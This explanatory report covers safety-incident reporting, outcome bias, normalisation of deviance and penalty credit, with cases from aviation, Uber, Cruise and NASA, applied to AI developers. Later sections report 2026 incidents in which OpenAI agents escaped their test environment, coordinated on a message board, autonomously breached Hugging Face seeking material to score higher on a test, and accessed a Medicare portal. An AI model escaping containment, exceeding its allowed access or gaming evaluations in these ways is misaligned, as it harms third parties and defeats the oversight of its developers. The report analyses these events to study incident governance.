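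Several of the experts GAO interviewed nevertheless thought that rate-based bonuses could discourage reporting. They expected the effect to be strongest when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large and colleagues would lose it too. Some said the effect is hard to measure because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records and so can't identify those who didn't report injuries. The two studies used weak measures and could therefore have missed an effect, though expert opinion isn't strong evidence of one.

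The most relevant result in GAO's review comes from a study of a large retail chain that tested workers for drugs after accidents. The researchers found signs that workers reported fewer of the minor injuries that are easy to hide. The model predicts this pattern because the tests make reporting any injury less attractive, but they change a worker's decision only when the injury is unlikely to be discovered.

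The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, acted without waiting for firmer evidence. It already barred employers in one of its recognition schemes from offering bonuses based on injury rates, and in 2013 it extended the ban to a second scheme, according to GAO. Both schemes exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, so without the ban a company could have faced less scrutiny by suppressing injury reports.

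"Zero accident" targets are even closer to a pass-or-fail standard. Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017) compared nine large British contractors that had apparently adopted some form of zero target with 11 that hadn't, using accident data from 2011 to 2015. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, gives the numbers:

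| | Companies with zero targets | Companies without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

The difference between 7 and 6 is small, and there were too few deaths to draw a conclusion. The rates imply that the companies with zero targets had about 58% of the total turnover. If the chance of a death were proportional to turnover, there would be about a one in nine chance that all four deaths happened at those companies.

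Neucom also objects that Sherratt and Dainty classified companies by reading their websites. A company can advertise a zero target and ignore it on site, and Neucom quotes a safety director who called his firm's version "window dressing for clients". Neucom says three of the deaths happened at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, which it would move to the other group. Neucom strongly favours zero targets, and its reclassification is also debatable, but its objection to using websites is fair.

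The study can't show that zero targets lead companies to hide injuries, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of this, because it has no separate count of injuries to compare with the official one. Hiding injuries would have lowered the recorded rate at companies with zero targets, but their recorded rate was slightly higher than at other companies. They could still have hidden some if their true rate was even higher. The study does suggest that adopting a zero target doesn't guarantee fewer serious injuries.

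### Reporting to someone who can't punish you

American aviation has dealt more directly with the drawbacks of reporting. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident, and the airline shared the lessons only internally. In December TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976.

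Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish the people who file them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of reporting. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

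The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, apart from those about accidents or crimes. It may still learn about a violation in some other way, for example from radar records. In that case it can find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence or qualification.
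3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In the model's terms, reporting takes a few minutes and protects the pilot if the violation is discovered, while staying silent leaves the pilot exposed. The FAA can still issue a "fail" verdict by finding a violation, but it has removed most of the penalty attached to that verdict. An organisation that wants more reports might therefore not need more generous wording in its postmortems if it can reduce the penalty for an honest "fail" in the same way.

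The exclusions limit the system mostly to near misses and minor violations. NASA forwards accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and crime reports to the FAA and the Department of Justice, without removing the names. A pilot who deliberately ignores an instruction gets no waiver, even if nothing goes wrong.

NASA received about 400 reports a month through the system at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, with more than two million in total. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could fix the problems, or about one for every 280 reports. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found a discrepancy between two of its charts and promised to correct it.

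These examples show that people report hazards and that organisations sometimes fix them as a result. They don't show how many accidents the system has prevented or how much of the reporting is due to the waiver. More flights and easier online forms also increase the number of reports, and airlines can now send NASA copies from their own reporting systems. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell by 39%, although the waiver hadn't changed. To measure willingness to report, NASA would need to know how many reportable events happened, including those nobody reported.

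The reports are also not a fair sample of what goes wrong. The FAA says fewer than 20% of them enter the database, and people who fear a penalty have the strongest reason to file. The database is adequate for finding hazards but a poor guide to how common each one is.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in an AI incident reporting system than in aviation. Removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A description of a thousand agents sharing a message board would identify the developer almost immediately. A neutral recipient could still protect the employee who reported the incident, or combine reports from several companies before publishing.

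### Four cases in technology

Uber's 2016 data breach is a clear case of concealment. Two hackers copied data about roughly 57 million riders and drivers, then demanded money. According to the US Department of Justice, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, announced the breach publicly a year later.

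Khosrowshahi said Uber had obtained assurances that the hackers had destroyed the data, but that he would not make excuses for the silence. Sullivan's lawyers argued he had protected customers' data and that disclosure was a matter for Uber's legal department. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. By then, Uber had agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by the US states.

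Uber was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the FTC about the company's security only ten days before he learned of the new one. With so much at stake, the wording of an internal postmortem seems unlikely to have made much difference. If the hackers did delete the data, the payment may have limited the harm. But containing the breach also made it feasible to stay silent about it, as in the last row of the table.

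In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early public statements described the other driver's role and its own car's hard braking but not the dragging. Its first written reports to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging.

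The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show officials a video of the crash instead of describing it. Internet problems kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm found no intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and another $500,000 after admitting in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

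The model fits Cruise badly. Officials were very likely to find out about the dragging, because the video existed and Cruise was offering to show it, so a team that had weighed the consequences would have told them. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, so its finding on intent deserves some doubt, but its explanation is more plausible than a careful plan to deceive. The case also shows how giving credit for containment can mislead. The car did brake hard, which deserved some credit, but Cruise's emphasis on the braking helped obscure a second safeguard that had made the injuries worse.

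Four outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, brought the German wiki episode to light when they discovered the posts by OpenAI's agents and took their findings to Reuters. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous sources said OpenAI had already known for weeks.

According to The Next Web's summary, OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already shared, but had handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI told Gizmodo that it couldn't respond to the claims because Reuters and the researchers wouldn't let it see the findings before publication. Gizmodo points out that this is a weak excuse if OpenAI already knew what its agents had done.

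The Next Web considers missing standards an incomplete explanation, because OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice. But the code doesn't clearly cover the wiki. OpenAI also published its own framework soon afterwards, which suggests that the lack of a procedure had been holding back some disclosures, though the bad publicity could equally have prompted the framework.

OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. Fifteen US states had demanded that it preserve evidence related to the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Even if no lawyer told them to keep quiet, executives might hesitate to volunteer another example of agents getting out of control.

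In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be true, because the first is about the observed harm and the second is about whether OpenAI's conduct was adequate. But a company that expects its conduct to be called unacceptable however small the harm may see little benefit in reporting an incident.

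The dates alone don't show that OpenAI hid the breach. If its staff noticed in June and said nothing for three months, that was a serious failure to report. If they discovered it in September while searching old records, the main failure was in detection, and fear of a verdict can't explain the delay because nobody knew about the breach until then.

### Which explanation fits best?

Fear of a failure verdict has less direct support in these four cases than the other explanations. Legal exposure is the best fit for Uber. Missing standards explain at least part of the wiki delay, and slow detection could explain some or all of the Medicare delay. At Cruise, the desire to win an argument about blame seems to have mattered most. That is at least related to fear of a verdict, though the verdict was the public's.

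These cases may be unrepresentative, because successful concealment is never discovered. They also involve whole companies deciding what to tell outsiders, where most of the consequences are legal penalties and bad press. A more lenient postmortem can't change those much, although reduced fines for self-reporting might. When an engineer is deciding whether to tell a manager, the internal verdict may be the most serious consequence. Edmondson's hospital units are closer to this situation, so graded verdicts seem more likely to help with reporting inside a company.

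The explanations call for different remedies. A clearer rule would help staff who think an incident is too small to mention, but not staff who are afraid of their manager. Better monitoring speeds up detection and also discourages hiding, because hidden incidents are more likely to be discovered. A reviewer can often tell which explanation applies by finding out when the first alarm went off, who knew about it, and whether staff argued about how to classify the event or about who would be blamed.

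AI companies could test the effect of verdicts better than hospitals or building contractors can, because their monitors count incidents separately from staff reports. OpenAI has already checked whether its monitor caught the cases that staff reported. A company could also measure willingness to report by taking the serious episodes that its monitor caught and staff knew about, and counting how many of them staff had reported.

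Suppose a company gives graded verdicts to a random half of its teams and keeps pass-or-fail verdicts for the rest. If the first group reports 60 of 100 incidents that a monitor detected and the second reports 40 of 100, the type of verdict probably affected reporting, provided the incidents are spread over many teams. The company would have to collect reports before telling teams what the monitor had detected. The result might also understate the effect of verdicts on incidents that no monitor detects, because staff who know they are monitored have less reason to hide anything.

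## How credit for containment affects later risk-taking

A milder verdict on contained incidents may encourage staff to report them, but it could also lead the company to take more risk. Suppose the postmortem in the database case praises the alarm and the backup. Managers conclude that the agent is safe enough, put off repairing the permission check, and also give the agent access to the billing system, which has no nightly backup. The company could lose far more than 100 records the next time the agent makes a mistake.

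The strongest argument against generous credit is that it can encourage people to take more risks later. People judge a decision by how it turned out, so after a near miss they feel safer and accept more risk. If near misses keep happening, they start to regard the failure as normal. Psychologists have tested outcome-based judgment and risk-taking after near misses in experiments, but the evidence that repeated near misses make a failure seem normal comes mostly from accident investigations.

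### Judging a decision by its outcome

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the same decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

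The students had all the relevant information the doctor had, so knowing the outcome gave them no more evidence about the quality of the decision. Most of them probably knew this. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the same bias.

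To measure trust, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in another experiment to imagine that a fellow student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was less than half red, but not after a red card.

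Of the 29 students who read that both draws had won, 13 became more willing to let the other student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students trusted the lucky chooser more, although the unlucky one had made the better decision. A company might likewise give more freedom to a team whose incident ended well by luck.

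Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the person judging it knows less than the decision-maker did, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead. Outsiders reviewing an AI company are often in this position. A reviewer with the full logs has less excuse for relying on the outcome.

### Feeling safer after a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure.

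Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. According to their online supplement, both groups in one experiment saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. They found that people with near-miss information tended to choose a riskier option. These people hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. If this also happens in AI companies, stating the correct probability in a postmortem won't be enough to prevent complacency.

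The effect of crediting containment on later risk-taking depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests resilience. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests vulnerability, counteracted this increase in risk-taking.

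Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found a similar pattern with a hypothetical hurricane. People who read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about one with obvious bad effects or about none. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic.

In these experiments, a near miss is an event that ended well largely by chance. They therefore show the danger of crediting luck, but some reassurance is justified when a safeguard works as planned.

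Suppose the company in the database case thought its alarm was equally likely to be good, failing 5% of the time, or poor, failing 50% of the time. The overall chance of failure would be 27.5%. After the alarm works once, it is almost twice as likely to be good as poor, and the chance of failure falls to about 21%.

But the company has also learned that its permission check has a bug. Suppose it had expected the check to fail once in 100 years and now expects a failure every other year until someone fixes the bug. Leaving aside the backup, its estimate of the yearly chance that both the check and the alarm fail has risen from about 0.3% to about 10%. The alarm deserves credit, but the company is in much more danger than it had thought.

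### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart when it returned to Earth, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA grew used to foam strikes over more than 20 years.

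NASA's original rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, and engineers had designed the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles to withstand only very slight impacts. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 damaged tiles. But shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

- **In 1983**, a large piece of foam came off a ramp where the tank joins the shuttle. NASA repaired the shuttle and closed the case, but the paperwork did not mention correcting the cause.
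- **In 1988**, debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.
- **In 1992**, after another loss of ramp foam, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue.
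- **In October 2002**, ramp foam hit a booster rocket. Managers broke with previous practice by not classifying the loss as an anomaly, which they would have had to resolve before the next launch. They asked for an analysis instead, and later postponed its deadline until after Columbia's flight.

At the review before the next launch, one argument for flying was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which were known to have lost ramp foam. The board calls NASA's reasoning seriously flawed. Flights on which the ramp foam stayed in place are no evidence about what happens when it comes off, so only three cases are relevant. If each loss had a one in three chance of destroying the shuttle, all three would still be harmless about 30% of the time.

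After foam hit Columbia, managers declined to have the crew inspect the shuttle or to request images of it in orbit. In 1988, mission control had told the crew of Atlantis to inspect their shuttle right away.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for people gradually redefining something abnormal as normal, often because of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. She popularised the term in a 1996 book about the shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She also wrote most of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

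The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains how each flight that survived damage made the next risk easier to accept. Engineers first found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. When similar damage happened again, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. They then treated the damage that shuttles had survived as a safety margin, which let them accept worse damage.

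On Challenger, the weak part was the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. After a January 1985 launch that followed three unusually cold nights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first ring in a joint and reached the second. Because the second ring was undamaged, NASA still considered it a working backup.

The board also blames tight budgets, schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation, so complacency after near misses is only part of the explanation. NASA did ground the shuttles for some other faults, including damaged wiring. The shuttle cases show how repeated near misses can lead to complacency, but not how often this happens, because investigators rarely study organisations that tolerated similar problems and never had an accident.

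### Giving credit without encouraging risk

One reply is to credit only safeguards designed for the purpose. Under this rule, NASA could not have taken comfort from the aluminium plate or from tiles that survived impacts they weren't built for. The results of these experiments are a good reason not to credit luck, but none of the experiments tested the rule. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the mistake with Challenger's O-rings, because engineers had designed the second ring as a backup and it had held.

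Another approach is to report both the safeguard's success and how close the incident came to being worse. The experiments by Tinsley and colleagues support this most directly, because people took less risk when they saw how close the disaster had been. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it admitted that its margin had been narrow. But readers of a postmortem that praises the alarm and warns about the margin may remember only the praise. It is also unclear whether the warning makes people more careful than they would have been without a near miss, or only cancels the false reassurance that the near miss gave them.

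A company could test how credit for containment affects later risk-taking by giving some managers a postmortem that describes only the successful containment and others a version that adds how close it came to failing. It could then compare how many in each group would give the AI agent more access before anyone repaired the failed check.

A stricter response is to require the repair of every safeguard that failed, even if there was no harm. This is also untested in these experiments, but its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how safe anyone feels. In 1983 it would have required NASA to deal with the foam as well as the damaged tiles.

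The rule would still need a test of whether the repair worked. NASA did try to stop the foam loss, for example by making small holes in the foam to release trapped gas. After heavy damage in 1997, it tested changes to another part of the tank's foam over nine flights, found them ineffective and eventually closed the case as an "accepted risk".

AI developers may not be able to repair everything. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying it was impossible to patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". A company that can't repair a safeguard should at least name the person who accepts the risk, set a date for reconsidering it, and limit what the system may do until then. In the database case, the agent should not be able to delete anything until the permission check passes a test.

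### The 2026 incidents as "warning shots"

People can see the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reassuring, because the immediate consequences were limited, or as a warning of something worse. Booth calls the breach serious and points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much more harmful.

Most public commenters treated the attack as a warning. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Booth it was an "important wake-up call" and asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing" that the attack was autonomous.

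Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people expected worse attacks once open models, whose guardrails users can sometimes remove, caught up. Many AI companies still signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. Many of them also joined an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, so signing the letter doesn't mean they found the attack reassuring.

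Commentators disagreed more about what the warning concerned. In the blog post *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, blames an ordinary security failure. OpenAI let every agent reach the package server, although security engineers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get out of any sandbox. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly "prosaic". Better isolation and monitoring would fix most of the problem if Horatau is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI also has to change how its models tend to behave.

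None of these people argued that the limited harm showed the safeguards were adequate. But people can be complacent without saying so, and OpenAI showed some signs of this before the attack. Mowshowitz emphasises that the team that saw the message board in May did not halt the work or tell senior staff. The anonymous employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that it had always tried to patch the holes.

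This resembles the normalisation of deviance, since OpenAI had seen models escape before without a disaster and carried on. But the evidence is weak. The team may not have understood what the message board meant, and one employee's remark doesn't show how managers judged the risk. OpenAI's tighter rules on monitoring and pausing also suggest the company did not find the attack reassuring.

The attack is better read as a warning, partly because the agents' narrow aim, and not only the safeguards, probably limited the harm. Booth reports that the agents were looking for material that would help them score higher on a test. Hugging Face did cut off their access, but agents trying to destroy data or spread to other companies might have done much more harm with the same access.

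## Safeguards and self-reporting in penalty decisions

Safeguards can also affect how severely a court or regulator punishes a company after an incident. Penalty credit is a lighter consequence given for safeguards, mitigation or self-reporting. It differs from causal credit, which is the finding that a safeguard reduced the harm. A company can earn penalty credit for a well-run safeguard that failed once, and it can lose that credit by hiding the incident, even if its safeguards worked.

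### Points under the US Sentencing Guidelines

Since 1991, US federal courts have had a points system that credits safeguards and self-reporting when an organisation is fined for a federal crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) explains how to calculate the fine. Judges don't have to follow the result, and most AI incidents won't lead to a conviction, but the guidelines are useful here because they put numbers on credit for safeguards.

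The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the organisation's gain from the offence, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5. Involvement by managers, similar past offences and obstruction of justice raise it. An effective compliance and ethics programme lowers it by 3 points, and full self-reporting by 5.

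Only organisations that have committed an offence need the credit, so none could earn it if every offence proved the programme ineffective. The guidelines therefore state that failing to prevent or detect the offence "does not necessarily mean" that the programme is generally ineffective. The judge looks at how the organisation ran the programme. Among other things, the board must understand and oversee the programme, and whoever runs it needs enough resources and direct access to the board. The organisation must also audit its own conduct, discipline offenders and fix weaknesses after an offence. Repeating similar misconduct counts against the organisation.

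Staff must also be able to report problems without fear of retaliation. This would matter for AI developers too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

An organisation forfeits the 3 points if it learns of an offence and unreasonably delays telling the authorities, though it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It usually also forfeits them if a senior manager took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. To earn the 5 points for self-reporting, it must report the offence promptly, before disclosure or an investigation is imminent, then cooperate fully and accept responsibility. If it only cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, it gets 2 points.

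Each score corresponds to a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which the judge applies to the base fine. With a base fine of $10 million, the ranges are:

| The organisation's conduct | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Earned no credit | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Had an effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | $4–8 million |
| Had an effective programme and fully self-reported | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | $0.5–2 million |
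| Fully self-reported, but had no effective programme | 5 − 5 = 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Had an effective programme, learned of the offence from investigators and cooperated | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Had no effective programme, learned of the offence from investigators and cooperated | 5 − 2 = 3 | $6–12 million |
| Had an effective programme, but delayed reporting and obstructed the investigation | 5 + 3 = 8 | $16–32 million |

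The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised the base fines in the fine table to account for inflation. A $10 million base fine now corresponds to offence level 27, or to level 28 if the offence happened before November 2026.

For an organisation that starts with 5 points, full self-reporting brings the fine down to the lowest range even without a programme. The programme matters more when the organisation learns of the offence from investigators. If it then cooperates, having a programme cuts the range from $6–12 million to $0.5–2 million. The credit therefore gives some protection to organisations that tried to detect misconduct but missed some of it.

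Limiting the harm can also reduce the fine by lowering the base fine rather than the score. Suppose a company recklessly exposes its customers to a $30 million loss, but a backup cuts the loss to $10 million, and the loss sets the base fine in either case. With a score of 2, the range falls from $12–24 million to $4–8 million. The range would fall just as much if luck had reduced the loss instead of a backup. But the judge must also consider non-financial harm that the offence "threatened", such as a risk to life, so a lucky escape doesn't count entirely in the company's favour.

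### Fines in privacy and AI law

The EU's GDPR gives authorities a list of unweighted factors instead of a points table. Under Article 83, an authority setting a fine must consider how much damage people suffered, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and what security measures the company had. It must also consider what the company did to limit the damage, how well it cooperated, and whether it reported the infringement itself.

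The UK Information Commissioner applied the same factors when it fined British Airways for weak security in 2020, and the case gives some idea of how much they can reduce a fine. Attackers had potentially accessed the data of more than 400,000 customers and staff, and the airline learned of the attack from an outsider more than two months after it began. The Commissioner set the fine at £30 million, then took off 20%, partly because the airline had acted quickly to limit the damage once it knew and had promptly told customers and the authorities. After a further reduction because of the pandemic, the airline paid £20 million.

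The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, treats a legally required notification as neutral in its guidelines on fines. A company can still earn credit for disclosing an infringement it had no duty to report.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position to the sentencing guidelines in a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that they were appropriate, which is hard without good records from before the attack.

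Article 99 of the AI Act covers fines by national authorities, mainly for high-risk systems and banned uses of AI. It repeats most of the GDPR's factors, including existing safeguards, mitigation and self-notification. Article 101, which lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, is much shorter. It mentions the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made under a code of practice or to the Commission.

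| Law | Maximum fine | Existing safeguards | Mitigation after the event | Self-notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 83 | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, or €20 million or 4%, depending on the duty | Named | Named | Named |
| AI Act, Article 99 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most duties, €35 million or 7% for banned practices | Named | Named | Named |
| AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Only through commitments | Only through commitments | Not named |
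| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not named | Not named | Not named |

For large companies, the EU maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

Under Article 101, the Commission could treat quick containment as making an infringement shorter or less grave, but a developer deciding whether to disclose a problem voluntarily can't rely on that. The gap is odd because Article 101 covers the developers of the most capable models, whose incidents could do the most damage.

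SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, which also leaves some room for mitigating factors. But it punishes developers only for failing to publish required documents, report incidents on time, tell the truth about catastrophic risk or follow their own safety frameworks. A developer whose model causes a disaster could owe nothing under SB 53 if it met these obligations, though it might owe a great deal under other laws.

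Punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise little. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, OpenAI promises that staff will investigate, escalate and remedy potential safety incidents "as appropriate". The framework covers models deployed outside the company and, for some risks, models used internally. A regulator would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken such a flexible promise while testing an unreleased model. A promise to pause a run within an hour of a serious alarm would be easier to check, but making it exposes a developer to more legal risk.

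### Lighter penalties and immunity

Some US laws reward companies for following recognised security practices before a breach. A January 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, a health-data law, requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether a healthcare organisation had such practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. Recognised practices include the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. If the organisation can show this, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or agree to milder settlement terms. It can't use a lack of such practices as a reason to increase a fine.

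The organisation can still be found to have broken the law, so this is a lighter penalty and not immunity. Several states go further with "safe harbours", which can defeat a claim altogether:

- Ohio's 2018 law gives a business a defence against negligence and similar claims over a data breach if it complied with a written security programme based on a recognised framework.
- Utah's 2021 law is similar, but a business loses the defence if it knew about a threat, failed to act in a reasonable time, and the threat then caused the breach.
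- Connecticut's 2021 law only blocks punitive damages, so customers can still sue for what they lost. The protection doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Suppose the company in the database case followed a recognised framework and these laws covered the loss of records. The 100 customers might recover nothing for negligence in Ohio, but they could still claim their losses in Connecticut. In Utah, the result could depend on whether a manager had known about the bug in the permission check and delayed fixing it.

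Texas has applied a similar idea to AI. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own adversarial testing, or through internal review if it follows a recognised framework for AI risk. But the law mostly prohibits building AI for particular harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, so it would seldom apply to an agent that escapes from a test.

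Immunity gives a company a stronger reason than a reduced fine does to invest in security or look for violations, but it also makes a mistake by the authorities more serious. If a regulator overestimates a programme and takes 20% off a fine, the company still pays the other 80%, whereas it pays nothing if a court makes the same mistake about a complete defence. Immunity is therefore easier to justify for minor violations, as in the waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes, than for incidents that seriously hurt people.

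### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

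The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by promising strict control over its tests. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying when AI agents depart from its instructions or goals, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

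Neither side's argument depends much on the observed harm. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. The limited harm might reduce a penalty, but it doesn't rebut a claim that OpenAI's testing still endangers the public.

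Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Few people could have predicted that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, and OpenAI says its AI used a previously unknown flaw to get in. But it was much easier to foresee that agents would leave the test environment and misuse outside systems, especially after the alarms of 27 June and 5 July. The broader description seems fairer for judging whether the safeguards were adequate, because the isolation was supposed to stop agents from reaching any outside system. To avoid outcome bias, the court should ask what OpenAI knew when it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, before the attack.

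OpenAI could reply that the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board. This may explain the mistake, but it is a weak defence for the company as a whole, since courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. The leaders' ignorance also matters less in judging adequacy, because under a good incident process they would have known.

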